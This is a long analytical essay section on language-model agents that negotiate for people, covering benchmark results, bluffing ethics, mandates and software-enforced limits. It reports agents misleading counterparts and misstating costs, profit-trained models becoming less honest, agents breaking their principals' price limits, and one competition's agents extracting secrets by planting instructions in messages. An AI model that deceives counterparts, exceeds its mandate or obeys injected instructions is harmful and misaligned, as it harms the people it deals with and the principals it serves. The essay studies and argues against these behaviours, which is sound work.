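Opus 4.7 gained a great deal from knowing its counterpart's type, whereas Cosentino and colleagues' sellers did worse when they knew the buyer's priorities. The two results come from different models and different tasks. An agent negotiating only the price can more or less work out what to offer from the counterpart's limit, but an agent negotiating ten terms still has to turn a list of priorities into a plan.

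Bergemann and colleagues' tournament gives an example of effective bargaining by a model that knows only its own limit. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller to close the deal. It captured 77.0% of the surplus in its deals and closed 95.6% of possible deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and captured only 24.3% of the surplus. It also had the lowest deal rate, 86.4%, despite its concessions. The researchers did not vary the models' tactics independently, so other differences between the models may explain some of the gap.

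### When both sides know more

In most of these tests, the agents had too little information or failed to use it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents on both sides receive more information. The study tested ten models, some as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Every agent was told to maximise its own gains, and copies of the same model usually played all the roles.

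The paper, from November 2026, covers three kinds of market. In the first, two agents who value two resources differently swap units of them. In the second, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item. The third is a double auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price. With *coarse* information, the agents learn the order of the other side's values or, when haggling, whether a worthwhile deal exists. With *full* information, they learn the exact values and costs.

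For trade and auctions, the table shows the total gains as a percentage of the most the agents could have achieved. For bargaining, it shows a score of 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², where v is the buyer's value, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. An equal split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. If the seller's cost is $60 and the buyer's value is $100, a price of $90 scores 0.75.

| Market | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
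|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Bargaining, up to six messages | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, up to six messages | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

An agent can be pursuing its goal even when the pair's total gain falls. In one trade that Erdogan and colleagues describe, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 with coarse information swapped two units of each resource, the best possible result for the pair. With full information, one agent gave one unit and got two in return. The pair's total gain fell to 75% of the maximum, but that agent's own gain rose, as its instructions required. Several models made more counter-offers of this kind once they knew the exact values. The newest models seem to act on such knowledge, unlike the informed sellers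 in the car negotiations.

When everyone in the auction knew everyone's values, sellers still demanded more than buyers offered, and profitable trades failed. These failures are harder to excuse, because the theorem on unavoidable losses does not apply when values are known. The agents had the same problem as two hard negotiators who each expect the other to yield. In the bargaining, Grok 4.7's score of 0.17 could come from failed talks or from lopsided deals. If every negotiation had ended in the same division, that score would mean one side got about 96% of the surplus.

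The same extra detail helped Sonnet 5 and hurt GPT-6 Sol in the same trades, so these results don't support a simple rule about disclosure. Anyone who runs a marketplace for agents would have to test its disclosure rules on the models that use it, and test them again when the models change.

### Training an agent on surplus

If general-purpose models fall short, developers can train a model to bargain. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models this way, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then trained by reinforcement learning, negotiating against GPT-4.1 and receiving a numerical reward after each attempt.

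The reward included up to 1 point for the model's share of the surplus and up to 1.5 for valid, working commands and consistent offers. A model earned nothing for surplus if it made no deal or a loss-making one, although the researchers' own definition of the game gives a loss-making deal a payoff of minus infinity.

For the smaller model as a buyer against GPT-4.1, the results were as follows. The last column multiplies the first two.

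| Stage | Deal rate | Surplus share per deal | Surplus share per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| After imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 28.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.8% | 20.4% | 14.2% |

Imitation more than doubled what this buyer earned, but reinforcement learning then undid most of the improvement. Imitation also raised the buyer's share per deal from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini, which neither model had negotiated with in training.

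Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the two stages have opposite effects, with imitation teaching the model to hold out and reinforcement learning teaching it to close. They attribute this to the surplus part of the reward, which can be positive for a deal but is always zero for walking away. This is consistent with the larger model's results as a seller. Its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation, then rose to 99.0% after reinforcement learning. But for this seller, closing more deals was an improvement. After imitation, the sellers' share of the surplus per deal was at most 68% in any price range, so this seller earned no more than about 34% of the available surplus per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it earned about 40%.

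A bias towards closing deals can't fully explain the smaller buyer's results. Its surplus per negotiation halved while its deal rate stayed the same, even though the reward was supposed to encourage surplus. The points for valid commands and consistent offers may also have contributed, or the training may have worked badly.

The reward's score of zero for loss-making deals is a clearer fault. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model, as a seller, broke its limit against o3-mini in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. Bergemann and colleagues propose penalizing such deals explicitly, training against a wider range of opponents, and teaching models to respect the limit before teaching them to pursue surplus. They call the study a pilot, and its models are now well behind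 the best available, but the mistake in the reward would be just as easy to make with a newer model.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, agents in Anthropic's Project Deal traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each with a $100 budget. Claude first interviewed the employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, the company's messaging system. Nobody could step in or approve a deal once trading began, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

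Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterward, but participants did not learn which run it was until the end. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

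People in the mixed runs were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so the two models can be compared fairly. The same person completed an estimated 2.07 more deals when represented by Opus than by Haiku (p = 0.001). Opus also got $3.64 more on average for 44 items that it sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other (p = 0.011). Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

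Across all 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so a buyer with Opus saved roughly 12% of the mean price. In the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more, so the cost of a weak agent evidently varies a lot between markets. Agents also chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic notes that this could inflate its estimates if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

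Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who asked for a tough negotiator got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set themselves. Buyers who asked for one paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.778).

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the participants chose their own instructions and Claude decided afterwards which of them counted as aggressive. The estimate is also imprecise. The reported p-value implies that the effect on a buyer's price could plausibly be anywhere from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so the study does not rule out that tough instructions save a buyer more than a better model does. Project Swap, its more controlled sequel, also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.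 An MIT competition provides a much larger source of evidence about instructions. MIT Sloan reports that entrants wrote the prompts for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations.

The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and they traded small items with colleagues using money the company had given them. One asked for an agent that would seem nice rather than like a haggler, which is sensible in an office but may be rare between strangers. The two models, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, are also out of date. Erdogan and colleagues tested Opus 5.5, and the gap between a current strong model and a current cheap one could be larger or smaller than the gap between the two older models.

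The people with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not significant. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. They could see the results of all four runs when they chose, whereas a principal in an ordinary market would see only one.

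## Honesty, secrecy and pressure toward the counterpart

Most tests of language-model negotiators score the terms an agent gets, regardless of what it wrote to get them. An agent told only to maximise its principal's surplus has an incentive to make false statements, especially about its own reservation value, whenever they would improve the terms.

Suppose the bicycle buyer's limit is still $100, and the seller asks how much she can pay before he names a final price. Her agent thinks the seller's limit is $60 with probability 0.7 and $80 with probability 0.3. If the agent tells the truth, he asks for $100 and she gains nothing. If it declines to answer, assume he asks for $90, so she gains $10. If it claims that she can't go above $70 and he believes it, he asks for $70 if his limit is $60, so she gains $30, but gives up if his limit is $80. Compared with declining to answer, the bluff raises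 her average gain by $11, to $21, and costs the seller $17 on average, because he either gets a lower price or loses a sale that would have benefited both.

If the seller doesn't believe the agent's claim that it cannot pay more than $70 and asks for $90 anyway, the agent is no worse off than if it had said nothing, so its objective gives it no reason not to try. Sellers who understand this will start to ignore such claims, and then a buyer who really cannot pay more than $70 has no way to convince them.

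### From silence to threats

An agent can also mislead or pressure the seller in ways that cost him much more than a bluff would. In these examples, the buyer will pay at most $100 and the seller will accept no less than $60.

| Conduct | Message from the buyer's agent | Possible result for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | "I don't discuss limits." | He keeps his own estimate of what she would pay |
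| Bluffing about the limit | "I can't go above $70." | He sells for $70 instead of $90 |
| Lying about the goods | "The maker recalled that frame because it cracks." | He thinks the bicycle is nearly worthless and sells it for $30 |
| Threatening | "Take $40 or I'll report the bicycle as stolen." | He sells for $40 to avoid something worse |

A seller who believes the bluff still knows what the bicycle is worth to him, so he won't accept less than $60. The lie about a recall takes away that protection, and he sells a $60 bicycle for $30. Sellers have even more opportunity to tell such lies. If a buyer would pay $100 for a sound bicycle but only $20 for one with a cracked frame, a seller who denies the crack and charges $80 leaves her $60 worse off than if she had bought nothing.

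A threat works by making failed talks worse for the other side. If a buyer threatens a bicycle seller with a false police report that would cause him $30 worth of trouble, the seller will accept any price above $30. Saying "I'll buy another bicycle if you won't take $70" is different, because it leaves the seller where he would have been without this buyer, though it is a bluff if there is no other bicycle.

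Withholding looks harmless in the table because there it concerns the buyer's limit, but a seller who keeps quiet about a crack can do as much damage as one who denies it. An invented rival bid is also hard to classify, since it misstates a fact about the world to mislead the other side about a limit. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* opens with the owner of an old car who answers a $1,000 offer by saying that someone else has already offered more, and treats such posturing as an expected part of haggling. It then asks whether a lawyer may do the same for a client.

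### The rule for American lawyers

Lawyers are a useful comparison because they owe loyalty to a client and some honesty to everyone else. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt in their own versions, sets the minimum for that honesty. As Todd explains for the District of Columbia Bar, lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. They must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it.

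The official comments leave considerable room for bargaining. Under Comment 1, which the University of Texas School of Law quotes in its teaching materials, lawyers must be truthful but generally have no duty to tell the other side about relevant facts. According to Comment 2, negotiators do not ordinarily treat estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. Todd concludes that the rule allows "a degree of guile".

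The law firm Stinson considers a case much like the bicycle bluff. A client has authorised its lawyer to pay up to $15 a share for a business, and Stinson asks whether the lawyer may say that $12 is "all I will offer". It reads Comment 2 as implying that everyone in a negotiation expects nobody to rely on such statements.

The protection ends where a statement becomes specific and checkable. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) discusses an example from the ABA's ethics committee, in which a lawyer violates the rule by giving a false cost figure while knowing the true cost is only $20 per employee. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* makes the same distinction and includes false claims to have evidence among the violations. A lawyer also may not settle a case while hiding the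 client's death, or misstate how much insurance is available, according to *Office of the General Counsel*, an article on legal ethics.

Under this approach, the buyer's agent could refuse to discuss its limit or claim that it can't go above $70, but it could not invent a recall. Inventing a rival offer of a specific amount would probably be prohibited too. Rule 4.1 doesn't specifically address threats, which other law restricts. The wording also varies by state. Minnesota's version, published by the Revisor of Statutes as *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, omits the word "material", and its comment says that a partly true but misleading statement can count as a misrepresentation. "The brakes are new" might therefore be a problem if the seller says it to draw attention away from the frame.

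The lawyers' rule suits software poorly for two reasons. First, it covers only statements the lawyer knows are false, and it is unclear how that test applies when a language model invents a detail or repeats its principal's mistake. A rule for agents could avoid that question by forbidding any factual claim about the goods that the agent cannot trace to its principal or to a document. Second, the lawyers' rule assumes that both sides expect posturing. Someone selling an old bicycle online may not expect it, and may assume that a computer program is reporting its real budget.

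### Whether a loyal agent may bluff

A *side constraint* is a rule the agent must keep even when breaking it would serve its objective. A constraint against dishonesty still applies when the stakes are high, which is when a counterpart most needs protection. If the designers instead penalize the agent $10 for each false statement, it will still make a bluff that earns an extra $11, and a larger deal will justify a larger lie.

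An agent's honesty also benefits other principals who use the same model. There may be thousands of them, and a counterpart who catches the model bluffing for one has reason to doubt it when it negotiates for the others. Each principal still gains from a bluff if everyone else's agent stays honest, so principals who choose separately are unlikely to preserve the model's credibility. A developer or marketplace can preserve it by requiring honesty from every agent.

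The argument for customary bluffing is that the agent owes its loyalty to the buyer, not the seller, and that "I can't go above $70" deceives nobody if both sides understand it as a bargaining move. Truthfulness can even mislead under such a convention. If sellers assume that buyers can always pay $20 more than they admit, an agent that truthfully states a limit of $70 will face a demand for $90 and lose the deal.

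An agent has honest ways to reduce that cost. It can offer $70 without claiming that $70 is the most it could pay. It can also decline to discuss its limit, provided it declines every time. If it stays silent except to confirm when it has reached its limit, an attentive seller can infer from its silence that it could pay more.

The principal can also make the claim true through strategic delegation, by instructing the agent to pay no more than $70. In the opening example, if the seller believes the claim, this earns the same $21 on average as the bluff. If he doesn't, he asks for $90 and the agent has to leave, whereas a bluffing agent could still pay. The honest commitment therefore beats silence only if the seller is more than about 48% (10/21) likely to believe it. It would be more useful to principals with reputable agents, which is another reason to protect an agent's reputation.

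A stricter rule than the one lawyers follow seems right for agents that deal with the public. They should not threaten or make false statements about the goods, rival offers or their own limits, but they should be completely free to keep their limits private. The case for banning false statements about limits is weaker between professional buyers who all know the conventions, and it also depends on how much bluffing earns.

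### What agents do when they can mislead

In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested this with simulated sales of cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. A buyer and a seller had up to six rounds of the split-the-difference double auction, and each sent a message with its price. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always worthwhile.

The researchers compared four information conditions. In the first, both agents knew both limits. In the second and third, only the buyer or only the seller knew both, and its counterpart knew its own limit and the range containing the other's. In the fourth, each agent knew only its own limit and the range containing the other's. Five models each played 320 negotiations against copies of themselves.

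GPT-5.2, acting as a judge that knew both limits, scored honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true statement 1, and withholding information without lying 2. The judge scored credulity on a similar scale, where 2 meant the agent evaluated claims critically and 3 meant it tended to trust them. The table compares the condition in which only the seller knew both limits with the one in which neither side did.

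| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share of surplus, seller informed | Buyer's share of surplus, neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58.3% | 40.4% |

These average scores don't show what share of negotiations contained a lie, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues say outright lies were rare. Since few scores were 0, an average near 1 means that most of the sellers misled the buyer without quite lying. In one of the exceptions, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller misrepresented its cost twice, once by naming a floor about $1 above its real one. Buyers were somewhat trusting when only the seller was informed. When neither side knew the other's limit, average credulity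 was below 2 for both buyers and sellers, except for Qwen3.5-9B's sellers, who averaged 2.05.

The informed agents' dishonesty did not get them better prices. Buyers got a larger share when the seller's agent knew their limit than when it did not, and sellers likewise did better when the buyer's agent knew theirs, which is the reverse of what game theory predicts. At one point the researchers attribute the uneven prices to deceptive agents facing credulous ones, but that would have favored the informed side. Their later explanation fits the results better: the informed agents' claims were not credible enough to move the price, and those agents conceded towards the extreme first offers of counterparts who knew less. However, the study did not compare the same agent with and without its misleading statements, so it cannot show how much bluffing affected the price.

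Training for profit made agents less honest. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on its own share of the surplus that included no term for deception. Training it as a buyer moved prices in its favor by about 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller moved prices in its favor by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money on average. This was partly the buyers' fault, since they should have refused prices above their limit.

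A model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals and destroyed up to 14% of the total surplus. Its messages stayed bland while its prices moved beyond what the other side could accept. An honesty filter that reads only message text could miss this pressure. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that developers need carefully designed rewards, honesty constraints enforced by third parties, or training against deception before deploying negotiators trained this way. The experiment covers one small model with its reasoning switched off, but the incentive it exposes follows from the objective.

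### Warmth and dominance

An agent can put pressure on its counterpart without saying anything false, by being cold, insistent and unwilling to explain itself. Many people assume that a machine should negotiate this way because its counterpart has no feelings to hurt. An international competition at MIT tested this assumption in February 2025. Its organisers first reported about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000.

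Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a tournament in which participants from over 40 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent. They could practise on the sale of a used lamp and then try their agent in an unfamiliar negotiation. The final agents met in a round robin, a format MIT Sloan traces to Robert Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments around 1980. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The organisers measured how much value each pair created, how much each agent claimed, how efficiently it negotiated and what impression it made on its counterpart.

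Agents with warm, empathetic prompts generally did better than cold or ruthless ones, mainly because they kept the other side talking and reached more deals. Dominant agents were good at claiming value when they reached a deal, but ended in impasse more often. In the transcripts, positive language, thanks and questions were linked to agreement, and long conversations to impasse. Warm agents also had to argue for their own interests to do well. The overall winner had instructions to work through its goals, possible concessions and the counterpart's priorities before making offers.

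These are associations among prompts that people chose to write, so participants who asked for a warm agent may also have written better instructions in other ways. The overall ranking also rewarded agents for leaving a good impression, which gave warmth a built-in advantage in the ranking but not in the deal rate. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The tournament average offers little guidance to someone who wants the best price from a desperate seller.

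Language models may also be easily swayed by warmth. Zhang and colleagues suspected that warm messages led the models in their price negotiations to concede too much, which would make friendliness an effective form of pressure. If developers train models to resist it, warm agents could lose some of their advantage.

Some agents in the competition extracted private information by planting instructions in their messages to the other side.

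### Keeping a limit secret while making trades

An agent must protect its principal's limit from deliberate extraction as well as from its own carelessness. One precaution is to keep the limit in a separate program that checks each offer, because the model that writes the messages cannot leak a number it has never received. It would be reckless to rely on the other side's agent using leaked information badly, even though the results in *Used Car Salesbots* might suggest that a leak is harmless or even helpful.

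When a deal has several parts, agents that reveal nothing about what matters to their principals may never find the trade that suits both. The American College of Civil Trial Mediators' *Ethics In ADR* makes a similar point about lawyers, who have no general duty to volunteer relevant facts but may miss a settlement by holding them back.

The bicycle buyer weighted delay so that avoiding a week's wait is worth $20 to her. The seller would gain only about $2.22 from keeping the bicycle for another week. Her agent could offer him a choice between $85 for the bicycle today and $65 next week, with no lock included in either deal. She values the two deals equally, but he gains far more from the first. His choice leads to an efficient collection day, and the agent does not have to reveal the most she would pay.

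This partial disclosure still weakens the buyer's position. The seller can now work out that avoiding a week's delay is worth about $20 to her, so he may charge extra to hand over the bicycle today even if he had been willing to do it for nothing. Full disclosure would be worse, because he could then ask for about $93, the most she would pay for the bicycle today without a lock. An agent can reveal less by saying only that she would prefer to collect it soon, but the seller then has to guess how much more to ask.

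A negotiator can also gain by lying about its priorities. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives an example in which Anna and Bart divide apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart's ranking is the reverse. Honest bargaining might give Anna the cherries, Bart the bananas and each of them half the apples. If Anna instead pretends to love bananas, she can "give them up" in return for all the apples as well as the cherries.

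The league rewarded such deception. Each agent earned a score for its deal, and each pair split one extra point in proportion to how accurately each had estimated the other's preferences. If one agent's accuracy was 0.8 and the other's was 0.4, the first got two thirds of the point. An agent could therefore gain by making bids that misled its opponent, even if those bids didn't improve its own deal. This makes the league a good test of how well agents conceal and detect preferences, but a poor measure of whether deception helps in an ordinary negotiation. Deception can also backfire, because Bart might believe Anna and offer her the bananas.

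A trusted intermediary can reduce the need for agents to disclose information to each other. Each agent reports its limit and priorities in confidence, and the intermediary either proposes a deal or announces that none is possible. This keeps the reports secret only if agents cannot repeatedly submit new ones. If an agent could submit a series of false limits and learn each time whether a deal was possible, it could find the other side's limit between $0 and $100 to within a dollar in seven attempts. The intermediary should therefore accept only one report from each side, or charge for revisions.

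Agents can lie to an intermediary too. As in Myerson's example, removing their reason to lie means letting some worthwhile deals fail. Human mediators who shuttle between separate rooms face the same posturing. According to Ezel, a website that summarises ethics opinions, the ABA's opinion on honesty in negotiation also covers them. Cryptographic methods can compare two limits without revealing them to anyone, but they cannot verify that either limit is true.

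The intermediary also has its own interests. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale gains from a higher price, so a buyer has reason to worry about telling it her limit. A flat fee per sale removes that conflict, though the marketplace still earns more if it pushes both sides to close. Because the marketplace holds the limits of everyone who trades there, a single breach could expose them all. For a $100 bicycle, the buyer may do better to keep her limit private and offer the seller a choice of two packages.

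## Setting the limits of the agent's authority

Even an honest agent with the right objective needs a *mandate*, which states what the agent may agree to without asking and under which rules. The mandate specifies the subject of the negotiation, the counterparts the agent may deal with, the price bounds and any forbidden terms. It also sets how long the authority lasts, how the principal can revoke it, and what the agent must disclose or keep secret.

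### A mandate for the bicycle

The bicycle buyer might write the following.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Subject | One used adult bicycle in working order |
| Counterparts | Any seller within 10 miles |
| Price bounds, all charges included | With a lock: $100 today or $80 next week. Without a lock: $93 today or $73 next week |
| Forbidden terms | Payment before she has seen the bicycle; instalments |
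| Duration | Until 6 p.m. on Friday or the first purchase, whichever comes first |
| Disclosure | The agent says that it is software acting for a buyer, keeps the price bounds private and makes no false statements |
| Revocation | A message from her ends the authority at once, and the agent withdraws any open offer |

The four price bounds come from the weights she gave to price, collection day and the lock. At each bound, the package is about as good for her as no deal. A single ceiling of $100 would have let the agent pay $90 for a bicycle that comes without a lock and that she can't collect until next week.

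Suppose a seller offers his bicycle today, with a lock, for $70, on condition that he can borrow it back for one weekend in May. The price is fine, but the buyer's mandate neither forbids nor permits a loan. If the agent assumes it can agree to anything the mandate doesn't forbid, it may lend out the bicycle on the weekend she needs it most. If it assumes it needs explicit permission, she may lose a $30 surplus over a condition she would happily have accepted.

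The principal could add a line about loans, but the next seller will want something else. Shahidi and colleagues point out that no principal can specify every edge case, so an agent also has to learn when to act and when to defer. A sensible default is for the agent to get her approval for anything she has neither approved nor forbidden, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests for access to computer systems.

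Companies need a mandate with more terms. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells authorization software, includes a limit on each transaction, a limit on total spending, and a rule on whether the agent may pass its authority to another agent. In the Kasbah marketplace, each agent had its own maximum price but no figure for how much money its owner had, which showed why a limit on total spending matters.

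A limit on total spending is also hard to enforce when agents share a budget. If a company has $1,000 left, two agents can both read that balance and each agree to spend $700. Blackburn and colleagues propose reserving the money before authorizing a purchase, so that the first agent's $700 leaves only $300 for the second.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in a program

An objective ranks the deals an agent might make, and a limit rules some of them out. Price limits protect the principal when the agent scores deals incorrectly, when it doesn't act on its scores, or when a counterpart persuades it to accept a bad deal. If the agent always scored deals correctly and acted on the scores, price limits would be redundant, because any deal beyond them would score worse than no deal.

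An agent needs an objective as well as a limit. An agent told only that it may spend up to $100 has no reason to refuse a price of $100 from a seller who would accept $60.

The principal can put the limit in the prompt, where the model has to understand it, remember it and obey it. Or she can give it to a separate program that works in three steps:

1. The model writes each offer or acceptance in a fixed format, with fields for price, collection day and lock.
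2. The program compares the fields with the mandate.
3. If everything is within bounds, the program sends the message to the counterpart. Otherwise it returns the message to the model with the reason.

Erdogan and colleagues blocked loss-making trades in *Who Should Know What?*, so their agents could not ruin a principal by accepting one.

Bergemann and colleagues found that most models usually stay within a limit set in the prompt, but some break it much more often against certain opponents. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of language-model agents in consumer markets, also found that some agents overspent or made unreasonable deals.

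South and colleagues give two further reasons to distrust a limit that exists only in the prompt. People word instructions ambiguously, and an attacker can plant instructions in the text the model reads. They conclude that instructions in ordinary language are useful as guidance but too unreliable to be the only control.

One proposal is to have a language model translate the principal's wishes into structured rules, which she reviews and ordinary software enforces. The translation can still go wrong. "No more than $100" might become a limit on the price field that ignores a $25 delivery charge, and she could easily miss the omission if she reviews the rules in a hurry.

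The program must also check the message before it is sent. A spending cap on the buyer's card blocks the payment, but by then her agent may already have accepted a price of $130.

### What a protocol can enforce

A program on the buyer's side protects only the buyer, but a shared protocol can impose rules on both sides. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) tests this approach by adding a checking program to Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents. The program sits between the two agents and returns a message to its sender if it breaks a rule.

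For bargaining, the rules cover the order of turns, a fixed deadline, the required fields and whether the proposed shares add up. The program also flags an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, as a possible sign of confusion. That flag is hard to interpret because every ordinary concession also triggers it.

In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units of A and 100 units of B between them. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second agent's values were the reverse. The total value is highest, at 400, when each agent gets all of the item it values more. An equal split of both items gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. Two Llama models each played 30 negotiations per condition. The table shows the average total value as a share of the maximum, counting failed negotiations as zero.

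| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

The fixed format helped both models, but adding the checks made no clear difference to the average. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasize that the checks made results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 6.6 to 5.8 for the larger one, which could easily be chance. Both models are small or dated, so we can learn little about current agents from the efficiency figures.

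Part of the smaller model's apparent gain was a measurement error. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations that their software had scored as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. In one of those two, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as its terms instead of on its own line. In the third conversation, an agent had added the word to its own counter-proposal. When real money is at stake, both sides need to know which messages count as an acceptance, which a fixed format makes clear.

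A protocol cannot make agents respond to incentives as theory predicts. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran auctions in which the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, so it can do no better than bid its true value. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled its true value in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B's did in only one. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, so anyone who checked only who won would have missed the difference.

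None of the bargaining rules in the paper compares an offer with a principal's reservation value. To make that comparison, a checking program shared by both sides would have to know the value, and neither principal should want to disclose it to a program she doesn't control. The shared program can therefore enforce turns, formats and deadlines, but the enforcement of each principal's limits belongs in her own private program.

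### Bad terms at a good price

Suppose a shop offers the buyer a bicycle today for $70, with a lock. Under the small print, she also joins a maintenance plan that is free for the first month and costs $15 a month for the next eleven, so she will pay $235 in total. The price limits in her mandate include all charges, which rules this offer out. A program that reads only the price field would still approve it at $70.

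Many other clauses can do similar damage. The shop might refuse returns, keep a deposit if she is late, or require her to buy all her spare parts there. She could list every clause she objects to, but a program would need to recognize each one however the shop worded it. A second language model could read the contract and would probably catch the maintenance plan, though the shop could try to mislead that model too.

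A closed list is safer. The program lets the agent agree only to terms that fit its fixed fields, together with a standard contract that the principal has already read. South and colleagues describe this way of controlling what an agent can do and call it schema validation. The agent can't accept a maintenance plan, because there is no field for it. It can't accept the weekend loan for the same reason, so the buyer may lose a good bicycle. The added safety seems worth that risk for a $70 purchase, but for a complicated supply contract a closed list might rule out most of the trades worth making.

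No format can establish whether what the seller enters is true. The program can require him to fill in "brakes: working", but only an inspection would show whether the brakes work.

### When a deal binds a principal who never wanted it

A limit the principal sets for the agent may not protect her against the seller. Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal's words or conduct lead it to reasonably believe she wants. It has *apparent authority* when something the principal said or did leads the counterpart to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

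Suppose the buyer sends a friend, Sam, to buy the bicycle. She privately tells Sam to pay no more than $100, but tells the seller, "Sam is handling this for me, so settle the price with him." Sam agrees to $130. He has no actual authority to pay that much, but unless $130 is suspiciously high, the seller could reasonably think he does. The buyer would then owe the seller $130 and could try to recover $30 from Sam for disobeying her. If the seller had read Sam's instructions, he could not have believed that Sam was free to pay $130.

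According to South and colleagues, this rule exists because trade would be slow and expensive if everyone had to investigate an agent's credentials before dealing with it. The rule puts the risk on the principal, who chose the agent and could have told the seller about the limit.

A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. If a court follows that view, the buyer can't argue that her software exceeded its authority, so she may be bound by a deal she could have escaped if Sam had made it. She could also have sued Sam for her loss, but with software she can sue only the developer, whose terms of service may leave the loss with her.

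The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 US states have adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. According to South and colleagues, the Act also offers relief to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, if the program gave no reasonable chance to correct it. This might help a seller who types $10 instead of $100, but not a buyer whose own agent overpaid, because her side made the mistake.

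Under another provision, if two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and one ignores it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. A marketplace could therefore require sellers to check an agent's authority before they accept an offer. A buyer whose agent had paid too much would then have an argument against a seller who skipped the check.

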